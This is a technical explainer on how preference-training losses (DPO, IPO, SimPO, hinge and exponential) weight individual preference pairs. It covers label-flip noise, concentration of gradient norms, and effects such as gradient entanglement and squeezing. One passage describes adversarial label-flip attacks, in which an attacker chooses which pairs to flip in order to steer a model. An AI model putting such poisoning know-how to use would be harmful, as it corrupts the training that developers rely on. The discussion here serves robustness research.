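# Which preference pairs dominate alignment training, and how robust statistics can find them

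## Preference pairs, the losses trained on them, and wrong labels

Developers usually train a language model first to predict text from a very large collection, and then to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Many then add preference training, in which the model learns from comparisons. Each comparison is a preference pair, made up of a prompt and two responses, one labelled better (the chosen response) and one labelled worse (the rejected response). Comparisons suit qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as tone or caution, and preference training has become a common tool for alignment, the work of making a model behave as people intend.

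The training loss, the function that training tries to minimize, determines how much each preference pair changes the model's parameters. A few unusual or wrongly labelled pairs can have an outsized effect. Robust statistics, the study of estimation from partly corrupted data, offers ways to find such pairs. One is the influence function, which measures how a fitted model changes when one data point's weight increases slightly.

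### Where the pairs come from

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic procedure. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a prompt, and a human labeller picks the one they prefer. Labelling interfaces vary. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on post-training, shows an eight-point scale from the early Claude models that allowed no tie, and a public comparison site, Chatbot Arena, that did. Almost everyone then reduces the labeller's judgement to a chosen and a rejected answer before training. This discards the strength of the preference, so a pair that the labeller found nearly tied is recorded the same way as a pair with an obvious winner.

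Much of today's preference data is labelled without humans. According to *Lecture 6* of Lambert's course, most modern preference datasets are labelled by a strong language model, and UltraFeedback was the first prominent open dataset of this kind. Where answers can be checked, code can supply the label, for example by marking a correct solution to a mathematics problem as preferred to an incorrect one. Some recipes don't judge the responses at all. Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the chosen responses came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion. These labels assume that the larger model gives the better answer, so they are wrong whenever the smaller one does. For programming tasks, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*,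 avoid such errors by checking both responses, so that every rejected program fails at least one test.

Human and AI labelers tend to make different kinds of errors. A chapter summary from the publisher Manning describes human preference data as high in noise and low in bias, meaning that people often make mistakes, but not all in the same direction. AI judges have consistent biases, and Lambert's book mentions biases toward long answers and toward answers that resemble the judge's own.

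### The Bradley–Terry model and the reward model

To learn from comparisons, a method needs some account of how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y), the reward, and makes the probability of preferring response a to response b depend only on the difference:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

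The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change this probability, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward.

The model also implies that a label favouring the response with the lower reward need not be a mistake. If the true difference in reward is 1, 27% of error-free labels will favour that response. A dataset with no errors therefore still contains many pairs that go against the underlying reward.

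In classic reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to the pairs. As Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, describe it, this is typically a language model with one extra layer that reads the final token and outputs a single number. Fitting it means minimising the logistic loss, the negative log-probability of the observed labels under Bradley–Terry. With y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss on one pair is

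−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to earn high reward, with a penalty for drifting away from where it started.

### The DPO loss and the margin

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues begin from the goal of the reinforcement learning step: maximise the expected reward minus β times the divergence between the trained model π and the reference model π₀, a frozen model from which training starts. The positive number β sets the price of drifting. This problem has an exact solution,

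π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it sums over all possible responses. But the equation can be solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Put this into the Bradley–Terry formula and the awkward term drops out, because both responses share the prompt and therefore share Z(x). What remains is a difference between two log-ratios. This is the margin:

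m = β { log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] }.

The DPO loss on a pair is −log σ(m), and training minimises its average over the dataset.

The margin is β times how much more the log-probability of the chosen response has risen since the start of training than that of the rejected response. If β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowered that of the rejected response by 15, the margin is 0.1 × 20 = 2. It is also 2 if the chosen response has fallen by 10 and the rejected one by 30. The loss is the same in both cases, and Lambert notes that in real runs the chosen response sometimes loses probability while the margin grows.

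DPO remains in use, mostly in open pipelines. Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 both included a form of it in late 2025. Lambert thinks that it gives a solid model but not the best one, and that laboratories with more engineering capacity use other methods. The analysis below also applies to reward models, because their loss has the same shape, with the reward difference in place of m.

### The gradient: one number and one vector

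Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, so a pair's gradient is its pull on the model. The chain rule gives it in two steps. The slope of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m). The gradient of m with respect to the parameters is β times a difference of log-probability gradients, the directions in parameter space that most raise the log-probability of each response. The reference model is frozen and contributes nothing. So the gradient for one pair is

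−β · σ(−m) · v, with v = ∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x).

Since β is the same for every pair, differences in pull between pairs come from the pair weight σ(−m) and the vector v. The weight lies between 0 and 1. It is large when the model's ranking of the two responses contradicts the label and small when the ranking already matches it. At a margin of 2, the weight is 0.12. With the labels swapped, the same model would have a margin of −2 on that pair and a weight of 0.88. The vector v depends on the texts and on how the model represents them. Swapping the labels reverses its direction but doesn't change its length.

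A pair can therefore dominate an update because the model gives a high probability to the opposite label, because the pair's responses produce a very long vector, or both. The two causes need different diagnoses, since sorting pairs by loss or margin finds the first kind but can miss the second entirely.

(Readers who compare these formulas with Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, which introduced a DPO variant named Hölder-DPO, will find two misprints there. The Bradley–Terry formula has exponentials of the rewards inside the sigmoid, and the gradient lacks the factor −β. With the sign missing, gradient descent would push the chosen response down.)

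At the first step of training, the weights do not distinguish between pairs. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) points out that the trained model and the reference model normally start as the same model. Each log-ratio is then log 1 = 0, so m is 0 and the weight is exactly one half for every pair, whether its label is right or wrong. The loss is log 2, about 0.693, which can be used to check an implementation. All the differences in pull at this step come from v. The weights spread out only as the model learns, and by then the wrong labels have already affected what it learned. If training starts from a model other than the reference, the margins are not zero at the start and this argument fails.

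### A model of wrong labels

The simplest description of label errors is the contamination model, in which a share ε of the pairs has chosen and rejected swapped. Such a swap is a label flip. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, let each true preference flip at random with probability ε, where ε lies below one half. The probability of observing "a preferred to b" then becomes

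(1 − ε) · σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)) + ε · σ(r(x, b) − r(x, a)).

With a flip rate of ε = 0.1, agreement drops from 95% to 86% for a pair whose reward difference is 3, but only from 55% to 54% for a pair whose difference is 0.2. Flips therefore reduce agreement most where the true preference is clear. They also keep agreement from exceeding 90% for any pair, whereas plain Bradley–Terry allows it to get arbitrarily close to 100%. The flip rate must be below one half because above that the labels would favor the worse response on average, and the data alone could not reveal this.

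Experimenters often create this kind of noise. *PLC-DPO* (2026), a study of label correction, swaps each training pair independently with a fixed probability, from 0 to 30%, and gives every method under test the same corrupted dataset.

Flipping a pair's label changes its gradient contribution by βv, whatever the margin m. The correct pair contributes −βσ(−m)v and the flipped pair contributes +βσ(m)v, and σ(m) and σ(−m) add up to 1. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) build on this identity in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* for log-linear models, whose scores are linear in fixed features, so v stays constant throughout training. In a neural network, the identity still holds at any moment, but v changes as the parameters do.

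At the start of DPO, a pair pushes the parameters by βv/2 if its label is correct and by −βv/2 if its label is flipped. If labels are flipped at random with probability ε, the average push is (1 − 2ε)βv/2, so at ε = 0.2 it is 60% as large as with clean labels. Random flips at this stage therefore weaken the signal and make it noisier, but they don't change its average direction. This assumes the flips are unrelated to the content of the pairs, and many real errors are related to it.

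### What can be wrong with a label

Random slips, such as when a labeller misreads an answer, gets tired or clicks the wrong button, come closest to the model, but even these are unlikely to be uniform. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement than simple ones, so the error rate varies from pair to pair. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) builds a similar pattern into labels that record which of two preferences is stronger, making a flip more likely as the two strengths get closer. Errors concentrated on close pairs do less harm than uniform errors at the same ε because, as the numbers above suggest, a close pair carries little information even when it is labelled correctly.

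Systematic bias is worse because the mislabelled pairs have something in common. Their vectors reinforce one another, so the model can learn a consistent lesson such as "longer is better" even when ε is small. Min and colleagues simulate labellers who favour longer answers, and labellers who favour flattery or agreement with the user, regardless of quality. In a training set of 15,000 pairs, they flip only 6.56% of the labels for length bias and 4.17% for flattery. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists labellers who prefer a fluent wrong answer to a correct one, and labellers whose standards drift over time.

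An attacker can do more harm than random flips by choosing which labels to flip. Yang and colleagues consider an attacker who flips the labels of at most K pairs, selected to steer the model towards a chosen target. The harm then depends on the vectors of the selected pairs, and the share of bad labels is a poor guide to it. An average over random flips gives no protection against this deliberate selection.

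A preference pair can have the right label but contain poor text, such as a film review full of meaningless chatter. Wu and colleagues call this pointwise noise, and they call a wrong ordering pairwise noise. To test how DPO handles pointwise noise, they put poor responses into the supervised fine-tuning that came before DPO and left the preference pairs unchanged. They conclude that DPO has some built-in robustness to pointwise noise, and Fujisawa and colleagues cite this result as a reason to concentrate on flipped labels, but the experiments tested a damaged reference model, not damaged pairs. Flipping the label of a correctly ordered pair with poor text would only make matters worse. A poor rejected response is also not necessarily a defect. Cai and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters to write code, and its success rate rose from 59.7% to 63.3% when they replaced rejected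 answers from a model of its own size with answers from a model of about one billion parameters.

The hardest case is real disagreement. One user wants a detailed answer, another finds the same answer long-winded, and neither has made a mistake. Bradley–Terry uses a single reward for everybody, so it represents a 60–40 split as a small reward difference, about 0.4, even if both groups feel strongly. The contamination model fits no better, since it assumes a true label that somebody flipped. Lambert lists whether disagreement is noise or signal among the open problems of preference data. If an audit counts the 40% as errors, its estimate of ε will be too high, and a filter based on that estimate will delete one group's preferences from the training data.

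## How the choice of loss weights each pair

DPO's logistic loss gives each pair the weight σ(−m). Other methods apply a different function to the margin, so a wrong label that has a modest effect under one loss can outweigh the rest of the data under another. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) writes the loss on a pair for many of these methods as f(m), where f slopes downward at m = 0 so that training begins by raising the margin.

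Tang and colleagues treat preference learning as binary classification. The two responses are the input, the label records which one is better, and the margin is the classifier's score. Ideally, training would minimise the number of wrongly ranked pairs, but that count is flat almost everywhere, so it gives no useful gradient. Statisticians have long replaced it with smoother losses, each of which can serve as a preference loss. DPO uses the logistic loss, SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses the hinge loss from support vector machines, and IPO (identity preference optimization) uses a squared loss. The exponential loss, used in AdaBoost, had no corresponding preference method when Tang and colleagues wrote.

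### Reading the weight off the loss

By the chain rule, the gradient of f(m) for one pair is

f′(m) · β · v,

with the same vector v as in DPO. The pair weight is the size of the slope f′(m). The sign of the slope gives the direction: training raises the margin where the slope is negative and lowers it where the slope is positive. To find the weight for any margin loss, differentiate it once and put in the pair's current margin.

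| Loss | f(m) | Pair weight | m = −5 | m = 0 | m = 5 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−m)) | σ(−m) | 0.993 | 0.5 | 0.007 | 1 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 below m = 1, then 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Squared (IPO) | (m − 1)² | twice the distance from m to 1 | 12 | 2 | 8 | none |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | e^(−m) | 148 | 1 | 0.007 | none |

Doubling a loss doubles all its weights, and halving the learning rate undoes this under plain gradient descent. The weights are therefore comparable only along a row of the table, between pairs under the same loss, and not down a column, between different losses. Compared with a pair at margin 0, a pair at margin −5 gets the same weight under the hinge loss, twice the weight under the logistic loss, six times the weight under the squared loss and 148 times the weight under the exponential loss.

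The logistic and hinge weights are bounded, so a pair with a margin of −50 counts about as much as one at −5. The exponential weight is unbounded. At a margin of −10 it is about 22,000, so one mislabelled pair can outweigh 22,000 undecided ones. The squared weight is also unbounded, but it grows only linearly as the margin falls and reaches 22 at −10. Even a bounded weight doesn't bound a pair's total pull, because v can be very long.

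None of these four losses gives a strongly contradicted pair less weight than an undecided one, and no convex loss can. The slope of a convex function never decreases from left to right, so if it is negative at 0, it is at least as negative at −5. Tang and colleagues include a non-convex loss, the Savage loss 1/(1 + e^m)², although they describe their family as convex. Its weight is 0.25 at a margin of 0 and 0.013 at −5. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also uses non-convex losses to resist wrong labels.

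### Why the squared loss pulls on pairs the model already gets right

The squared loss gives a pair at margin 5 the weight of 8 in the table, four times that of an undecided pair, even though the model already ranks it correctly by a wide margin. The slope there is positive, so training on the pair lowers its margin.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed the squared loss to fix a weakness in DPO. When every label for a comparison favours the same response, only an infinite reward difference fits the data under Bradley–Terry. The logistic weight shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, and no label favours the other response, so the best fit gives the losing response a probability of zero whatever the value of β. Such agreement is common in small samples. If 80% of people prefer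 one response and the dataset has only one or two labels for the comparison, those labels will often agree.

IPO instead sets a target for the margin. The original version regresses the log-ratio gap (m/β in the notation used here) towards 1/(2τ), where τ is the regularisation strength. Tang and colleagues rescale this so that the target margin is 1. The loss raises the margin when it is below the target and brings the model back towards the reference model when it is above.

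Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared DPO and IPO on a toy problem with three possible responses and one label for each of the three pairs, all consistent with a single ranking. They ran each setting ten times for 18,000 steps. DPO moved all the probability to the top response at every τ they tried, while IPO stayed near the uniform reference when τ was large. The example isolates the mechanism well, but it is much weaker evidence about language models, where pairs share parameters and training usually stops long before the margins grow very large.

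Tang and colleagues compared the losses on a summarisation task, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. They trained with each loss for 20,000 steps at a range of β values. The losses reached similar peak win rates at similar distances from the reference model, but the best β was about 1 for the squared loss and about 10 for most of the others. Choosing β well mattered more than choosing the loss. The comparison concerned drift from the reference model, so it doesn't show how the losses would compare on data with many wrong labels.

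Under the squared loss, a pair at margin 7 and a pair at margin −5 both have weight 12, so sorting a dataset by weight mixes the best-fitted pairs with the most contradicted ones. Sorting by the signed slope of the loss separates them.

Wrong labels also interact with correct ones differently under the two losses. If a correctly labeled pair has margin 5, a copy with its label flipped has margin −5. Under the logistic loss, the two pull the model in opposite directions, and the flipped copy pulls 148 times as hard. Under the squared loss, both weaken the model's preference for the better response, because the loss lowers the correct pair's margin and raises the flipped copy's. If 10% of otherwise identical pairs have flipped labels, the pulls cancel when the correct pairs' margin is 0.8 under the squared loss and 2.2 under the logistic loss. With clean labels, that margin would settle at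 1 under the squared loss and keep growing under the logistic loss.

### What β changes

The log-ratio gap Δ = m/β depends only on the trained model and the reference model. The slope of the DPO loss in Δ is −β · σ(−βΔ), where the β in front scales every pair's gradient equally and the β inside the sigmoid determines how unequal the weights become as the model changes during training.

Suppose training has produced one pair with a gap of 20 and another with a gap of −20. At β = 0.01, their margins are 0.2 and −0.2, and their weights are 0.45 and 0.55. At β = 0.1, the weights are 0.12 and 0.88. At β = 0.5, the first pair has a weight of about 0.00005 and the second almost exactly 1. For the same gaps, a larger β concentrates the updates on the pairs whose labels the model contradicts.

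The scaling effect is easiest to see at the first step, where every slope has size β/2. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, measured initial gradients on a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and found them proportional to β to within about 2% over a twentyfold range. A very small β can therefore stall training. Kruzhilov models this by supposing that a pair stops mattering once its slope falls below a tolerance t, which gives a final gap of

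Δ = (1/β) · log(β/t − 1), for β above 2t.

When β is at or below 2t, training never gets started. The final gap is largest when β is about 4.6t and shrinks at higher values. Runs with plain stochastic gradient descent followed this pattern. The trained model ended further from the reference at β = 0.002 (a KL divergence of 0.83 per token) than at β = 0.01 (0.54), and it barely moved at the smallest values. These thresholds depend on the optimiser and learning rate. AdamW, a widely used optimiser, rescales each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradient, which hides much of the effect of the common factor β. It cannot equalise the pairs' influence, because it acts on the batch gradient after the pairs' gradients have been added together.

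Dividing the loss by β removes the factor of β common to all pairs, so β affects only their relative weights. As β then goes to zero, the slope tends to one half for every pair, whatever its gap. In this limit, correctly and incorrectly labeled pairs keep equal weight for the whole run, and no pair drops out. Kruzhilov found this limiting case less stable than any run with a positive β.

Implementations of IPO need a separate check because papers scale the squared loss differently. At the first step, the loss's slope in Δ has size 1 in the original version, 2β in Tang and colleagues' version and 1/β in the version that Kruzhilov lists. Lowering the regularisation setting therefore leaves the first update unchanged, shrinks it or enlarges it, respectively.

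Models with similar loss curves can differ substantially. Kruzhilov trained two DPO models on UltraFeedback, one with β = 0.01 and the other with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. Their validation losses nearly coincided, but their KL divergences from the reference differed about threefold and their win rates on a chat benchmark differed by about 14 percentage points. Pair weights depend only on m, so two runs can have nearly the same weights even when one model has moved much further from the reference.

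### SimPO: unequal weights from the first step

DPO's equal starting weights depend on its reference model, which Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) does not use. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) defines the reward of a response as β times its average log-probability per token. If s is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, the loss is −log σ(s − γ), where γ is a target that s should exceed. The pair's weight is σ(γ − s).

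Before training on the preference data, s reflects the probabilities that the fine-tuned model already assigns to the responses. With β = 2 and γ = 1, which lie in the range Meng and colleagues recommend, the weight is 0.73 if both responses have the same average log-probability, 0.88 if the rejected response is ahead by 0.5 per token, and 0.12 if the chosen response is ahead by 1.5 per token. SimPO thus starts by giving more weight to pairs whose labels disagree with the model's probabilities. Some of those pairs have wrong labels. In others, the rejected response is bland and predictable, and the chosen one contains names or figures to which any model would assign low probability.

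The original SLiC method has the same property. *SLiC-HF* (2023), which applied it to human feedback, sets the hinge on raw log-probabilities with no reference model, so a pair starts with full weight or none. Total log-probability falls with length, so a pair with a long chosen response and a short rejected one will usually start with full weight.

In SimPO, the scaling factor β also changes the relative weight of pairs. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that raising β strengthens the gradients of wrongly ordered pairs and weakens those of well-separated pairs. With γ set aside, the slope for a pair whose chosen response leads by 0.5 per token falls from 0.38 at β = 5 to 0.07 at β = 10. A small increase in β still strengthens the gradient of a correctly ordered pair when s is between 0 and about 1.28, and weakens it only above that point.

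The target γ determines how long a pair stays active. Fan and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on pairs with small initial reward gaps, using β = 2. Its win rate was 3.2% at γ = 6 and 49.5% at γ = 1. This is probably because, at γ = 6, nearly every pair keeps close to full weight until the chosen response leads by several units of log-probability per token, and a model can hardly reach that gap without damaging its text. With large-gap pairs and β = 10, the same change in γ moved the win rate by only about one percentage point.

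SimPO's length normalisation also changes the vector. It divides each response's gradient by that response's length, so the chosen and rejected gradients no longer have equal multipliers. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, handle such cases by giving each response its own multiplier. They also need separate multipliers for losses with an extra term that raises the chosen response's log-probability. With such a term, a pair whose hinge weight is zero still changes the model, so the pair weight alone doesn't measure the pair's effect.

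### Measuring concentration in a real run

The quantity to measure is the norm (length) of each pair's full gradient. For DPO this is n = β · σ(−m) · ‖v‖, and for any other loss it is the norm of whatever gradient the code computes for that pair alone. The procedure is short:

1. Take a saved checkpoint and a random sample of training pairs, and switch off dropout.
2. Run each pair through the loss separately, and record its margin, its weight and its gradient norm over the parameters that training updates.
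3. Add up the norms, and find the share that belongs to the largest 1% of pairs.
4. Compute the effective number of pairs, (sum of norms)² / (sum of squared norms).
5. Repeat with the same pairs at several checkpoints, including the first.

If all N pairs have equal norms, the top 1% holds 1% of the total and the effective number is N. If only k pairs have nonzero norms, and those norms are equal, the effective number is k. If 99 pairs have norm 1 and one pair has norm 50, the large pair holds 50/149, or 34%, of the total. The effective number is then 149² / (99 + 2,500) = 8.5, so by this measure the total is as concentrated as if eight or nine pairs shared it equally.

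The same measures show how the choice of loss affects each pair's weight. Suppose that late in training, 95 pairs have a margin of 3, 5 pairs have a margin of −3, and all the vectors have the same length.

| Loss | Share held by the five contradicted pairs | Effective number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | 10% | 95.9 |
| Logistic | 51% | 18.1 |
| Exponential | 96% | 5.5 |
| Hinge | 100% | 5.0 |

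The hinge loss bounds the weight on each pair, but all of the weight still falls on the five pairs because the other 95 no longer contribute to the gradient. The squared loss spreads the weight most evenly, but it lowers the margins of the 95 well-ranked pairs. A diagnosis should therefore check both how concentrated the weights are and whether they are bounded, since one doesn't determine the other.

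Ordinary training logs can't replace step 2 because they record the norm of a batch's average gradient, in which the gradients of individual pairs partly cancel. Kruzhilov warns against reading this norm as a typical per-pair norm. For example, a hundred gradients of norm 1 at right angles to one another average to a gradient of norm 0.1.

Per-pair gradients are slow to compute. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) needed about six hours on one H100 graphics processor to compute them for 5,000 pairs with a one-billion-parameter model and compare each with a validation gradient. A forward pass over the same pairs took two and a half minutes. Margins need only forward passes (plus one through the reference model for DPO), so it is practical to compute weights for the whole dataset and gradient norms for a sample.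 A sample of 500 has only five pairs in its top 1%, so the top share estimated from it will be unstable, and the sample may miss the most extreme pairs.

Comparing how concentrated the weights and the full norms are also helps to find why some pairs dominate. If the weights are nearly equal but the norms are not, the difference comes from the vectors, as at the first step of DPO.

Published measurements give some reason to expect that a small share of pairs contributes most of the gradient. *ConfPO* (2025) measured the gradient norms of individual tokens in preference training and found that a small subset contributes most of the signal. This doesn't settle how concentrated the signal is across pairs, since each pair's gradient combines those of hundreds of tokens. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) proved that a prompt can produce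 only a small DPO gradient if the model's preferences vary little across pairs of responses to it. A model trained on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance did better than one trained on the full set. High variance does not guarantee a large gradient, but the training result makes it risky to delete the pairs with the largest gradient norms without reading them.

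## Why very unlikely rejected responses can dominate an update

A pair's influence on the update depends on the vector v as well as the pair weight, and much of the recent debate about v concerns the rejected response's contribution to it. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking DPO* that rejected responses dominate DPO training, and that the gradient grows without limit as a rejected response becomes less likely. Whether they are right depends on which variable we differentiate the loss with respect to.

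### Probability, log-probability and logits

Let p⁺ and p⁻ be the probabilities that the model in training gives to the chosen and rejected responses. With respect to p⁻, the derivative of the DPO loss is

β · σ(−m) / p⁻.

As p⁻ falls, the margin rises and the pair weight σ(−m) shrinks, which only partly offsets the division by p⁻. At large margins the weight is close to e^(−m), which is proportional to (p⁻)^β if p⁺ stays fixed, so the derivative scales as (p⁻)^(β−1). For any β below 1, the derivative grows without limit as p⁻ approaches 0, and DPO normally uses a β of about 0.1 or less.

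The derivative with respect to log p⁻ is β · σ(−m), which never exceeds β and shrinks as the rejected response becomes less likely. The two derivatives compare as follows when β = 0.1 and the chosen response's probability is unchanged.

| Fall in log p⁻ since the start | Pair weight | Derivative by log p⁻ | Derivative by p⁻, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.027 | 12,000 |
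| 20 | 0.12 | 0.012 | 120 million |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.0007 | 7 × 10¹⁹ |

A third option is to differentiate with respect to the logits, the raw scores that softmax converts into next-token probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. If a token in the response has probability p, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, which is close to 0 for an expected token and close to 1 for a surprising one. In a response of 100 tokens, these derivatives sum to 10 if each token has probability 0.9, and to 95 if each has probability 0.05. The sum then levels off, reaching only 99.5 at probability 0.005, although the whole response is 10¹⁰⁰ times less likely than at 0.05.

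### What reaches the parameters

An optimiser updates network parameters, so we need the gradient with respect to those parameters. The chain rule gives this as the derivative with respect to p⁻ times the parameter gradient of p⁻, which equals p⁻ · ∇ log π(y⁻ | x). The factor p⁻ cancels the 1/p⁻ in the derivative, leaving β · σ(−m) · ∇ log π(y⁻ | x), so the explosive growth in the last column of the table doesn't carry over to the parameter gradient. Standard implementations work with log-probabilities and never divide by p⁻.

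The bound of β doesn't limit the size of the update, because the log-probability gradient can itself be large. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so an unlikely response tends to produce a larger gradient. The sum of 1 − p over the response is only a proxy for the gradient's size, which also depends on how strongly the parameters affect the logits and on whether the contributions of different tokens reinforce or cancel one another. The sum also grows with the number of tokens, so 1,000 tokens at probability 0.9 give 100, while 100 tokens at probability 0.05 give only 95.

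A rejected response's effect on the update depends more on how it became unlikely than on how unlikely it is. If training lowered its probability, the margin has grown and the pair weight has shrunk, but if it was already unlikely under the reference model, the margin starts at zero and the weight at one half. The next table shows the pair weight times the sum of 1 − p over a rejected response of 100 tokens, again with the chosen response unchanged.

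| Probability per token | Already so under the reference model | Lowered from 0.9 by training, β = 0.1 | Lowered from 0.9 by training, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.14 | 18 |
| 0.05 | 47.5 | below 0.001 | 5 |

So the claim holds best for responses that another model or a person wrote and that the trained model would almost never produce. For responses that DPO itself has made unlikely, it holds only when β is very small or when the chosen response's probability also falls, which keeps the margin small. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that take images as well as text, attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected responses with a small loss whose gradient stays large because the pair weight doesn't suppress it enough. By this arithmetic, the gradient should stay large mainly under those two conditions.

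The same applies to chosen responses. An unlikely chosen response has logit derivatives as large as those of an equally unlikely rejected one, and the same pair weight multiplies both sets of derivatives. To screen a dataset, one can compute the sum of 1 − p for each chosen and rejected response in a single forward pass, then compare these sums with true gradient norms on a small sample.

### The imbalance between chosen and rejected

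In *AdaDPO*, Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) start from a ratio that Feng and colleagues derived in 2024. If a model gives the chosen response probability p⁺ and the rejected one p⁻, the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to p⁺ is p⁻/p⁺ times the derivative with respect to p⁻, ignoring signs. With probabilities of 0.10 and 0.02, for example, the derivative for the chosen response is one fifth of that for the rejected one. Chen and colleagues conclude that DPO mainly teaches a model to avoid bad answers, and more so as the model learns to prefer good ones.

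They also acknowledge that the derivatives with respect to log-probability are exactly balanced, which weakens the conclusion. Suppose a training step raises log p⁺ by 0.01 and lowers log p⁻ by 0.01. The chosen probability then rises by about 0.001 and the rejected one falls by about 0.0002. In absolute terms, the chosen probability changes about five times as much, the reverse of what the ratio suggests. The parameter update can still be unbalanced if the two log-probability gradients differ in length, and Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected gradient is often longer.

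### How both probabilities can fall

Write g⁺ and g⁻ for the two log-probability gradients, so that v = g⁺ − g⁻. A small DPO step changes the log-probabilities approximately by

- chosen: C · (‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻)
- rejected: C · (g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²)

where C is the learning rate times β times the pair weight. The margin always grows, since the first change minus the second is C · ‖v‖². But the chosen response loses probability whenever the inner product g⁺·g⁻ exceeds ‖g⁺‖². If g⁺ has length 1, g⁻ has length 3 and the cosine between them is 0.5, the inner product is 1.5. The chosen log-probability changes by −0.5C and the rejected one by −7.5C. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement.

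The inner product is large when the responses share many tokens. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short texts, with the correct label as the chosen response and the opposite label as the rejected one. When the responses were single words, training raised the probability of the chosen one. When both words were followed by the same ending, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", training lowered the chosen response's probability, and longer endings lowered it more. The gradients for the contrasting words pointed in opposite directions, but those for the shared words were nearly parallel.

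The experiment supports the mechanism more strongly than the exact condition. In the runs with shared endings, the chosen response's log-probability fell even though the measured inner products had not crossed the threshold. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the small-step approximation is too loose. On a summarisation dataset, they also saw the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fall under DPO in models with seven and eight billion parameters.

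### Where the lost probability goes

If both responses lose probability, other outputs must gain it. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found that most of it goes to whichever output was already most likely. They call this the squeezing effect and prove it for a simple classifier with a softmax output.

A gradient step that lowers the log-probability of a token with probability p reduces that token's logit in proportion to 1 − p. It raises every other token's logit in proportion to that other token's own probability, so the most likely of them rises the most. The table shows the effect of one step of size 1 on the logits of a four-token vocabulary.

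| Token | Before | After a step against D | After a step against A instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 95.7% | 88.6% |
| B | 6% | 2.8% | 6.9% |
| C | 3% | 1.3% | 3.4% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

The step against D, the least likely token, takes less than one percentage point from D and almost five points from B and C, which were not part of the comparison. The same step against A spreads a little probability over the other tokens. Pushing down an already unlikely response therefore takes the most probability from responses outside the comparison, even though that response has the least probability to lose.

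DPO pushes each rejected response down while pushing a chosen one up, which complicates the argument. In the thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), Ren notes that the squeezing cancels when both pushes act on the same next-token prediction with equal strength. They cancel completely only at the first token where the responses differ. After that, the contexts differ, as with "I think" and "I don't believe", and the effects can accumulate. Ren tested this by training a toy model with 16 tokens on random sequences, pushing some up and an equal number down. The model's predictions became more concentrated, whereas pushing up alone made them flatter.

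Evidence from language models is consistent with this explanation. In the thesis, DPO lowered the probability of the chosen response, of rephrasings of it and even of scrambled sentences that never appeared in training. It raised the probability of a sequence built by taking the model's most likely token at each position. This may explain why models trained too long with DPO sometimes repeat stock phrases.

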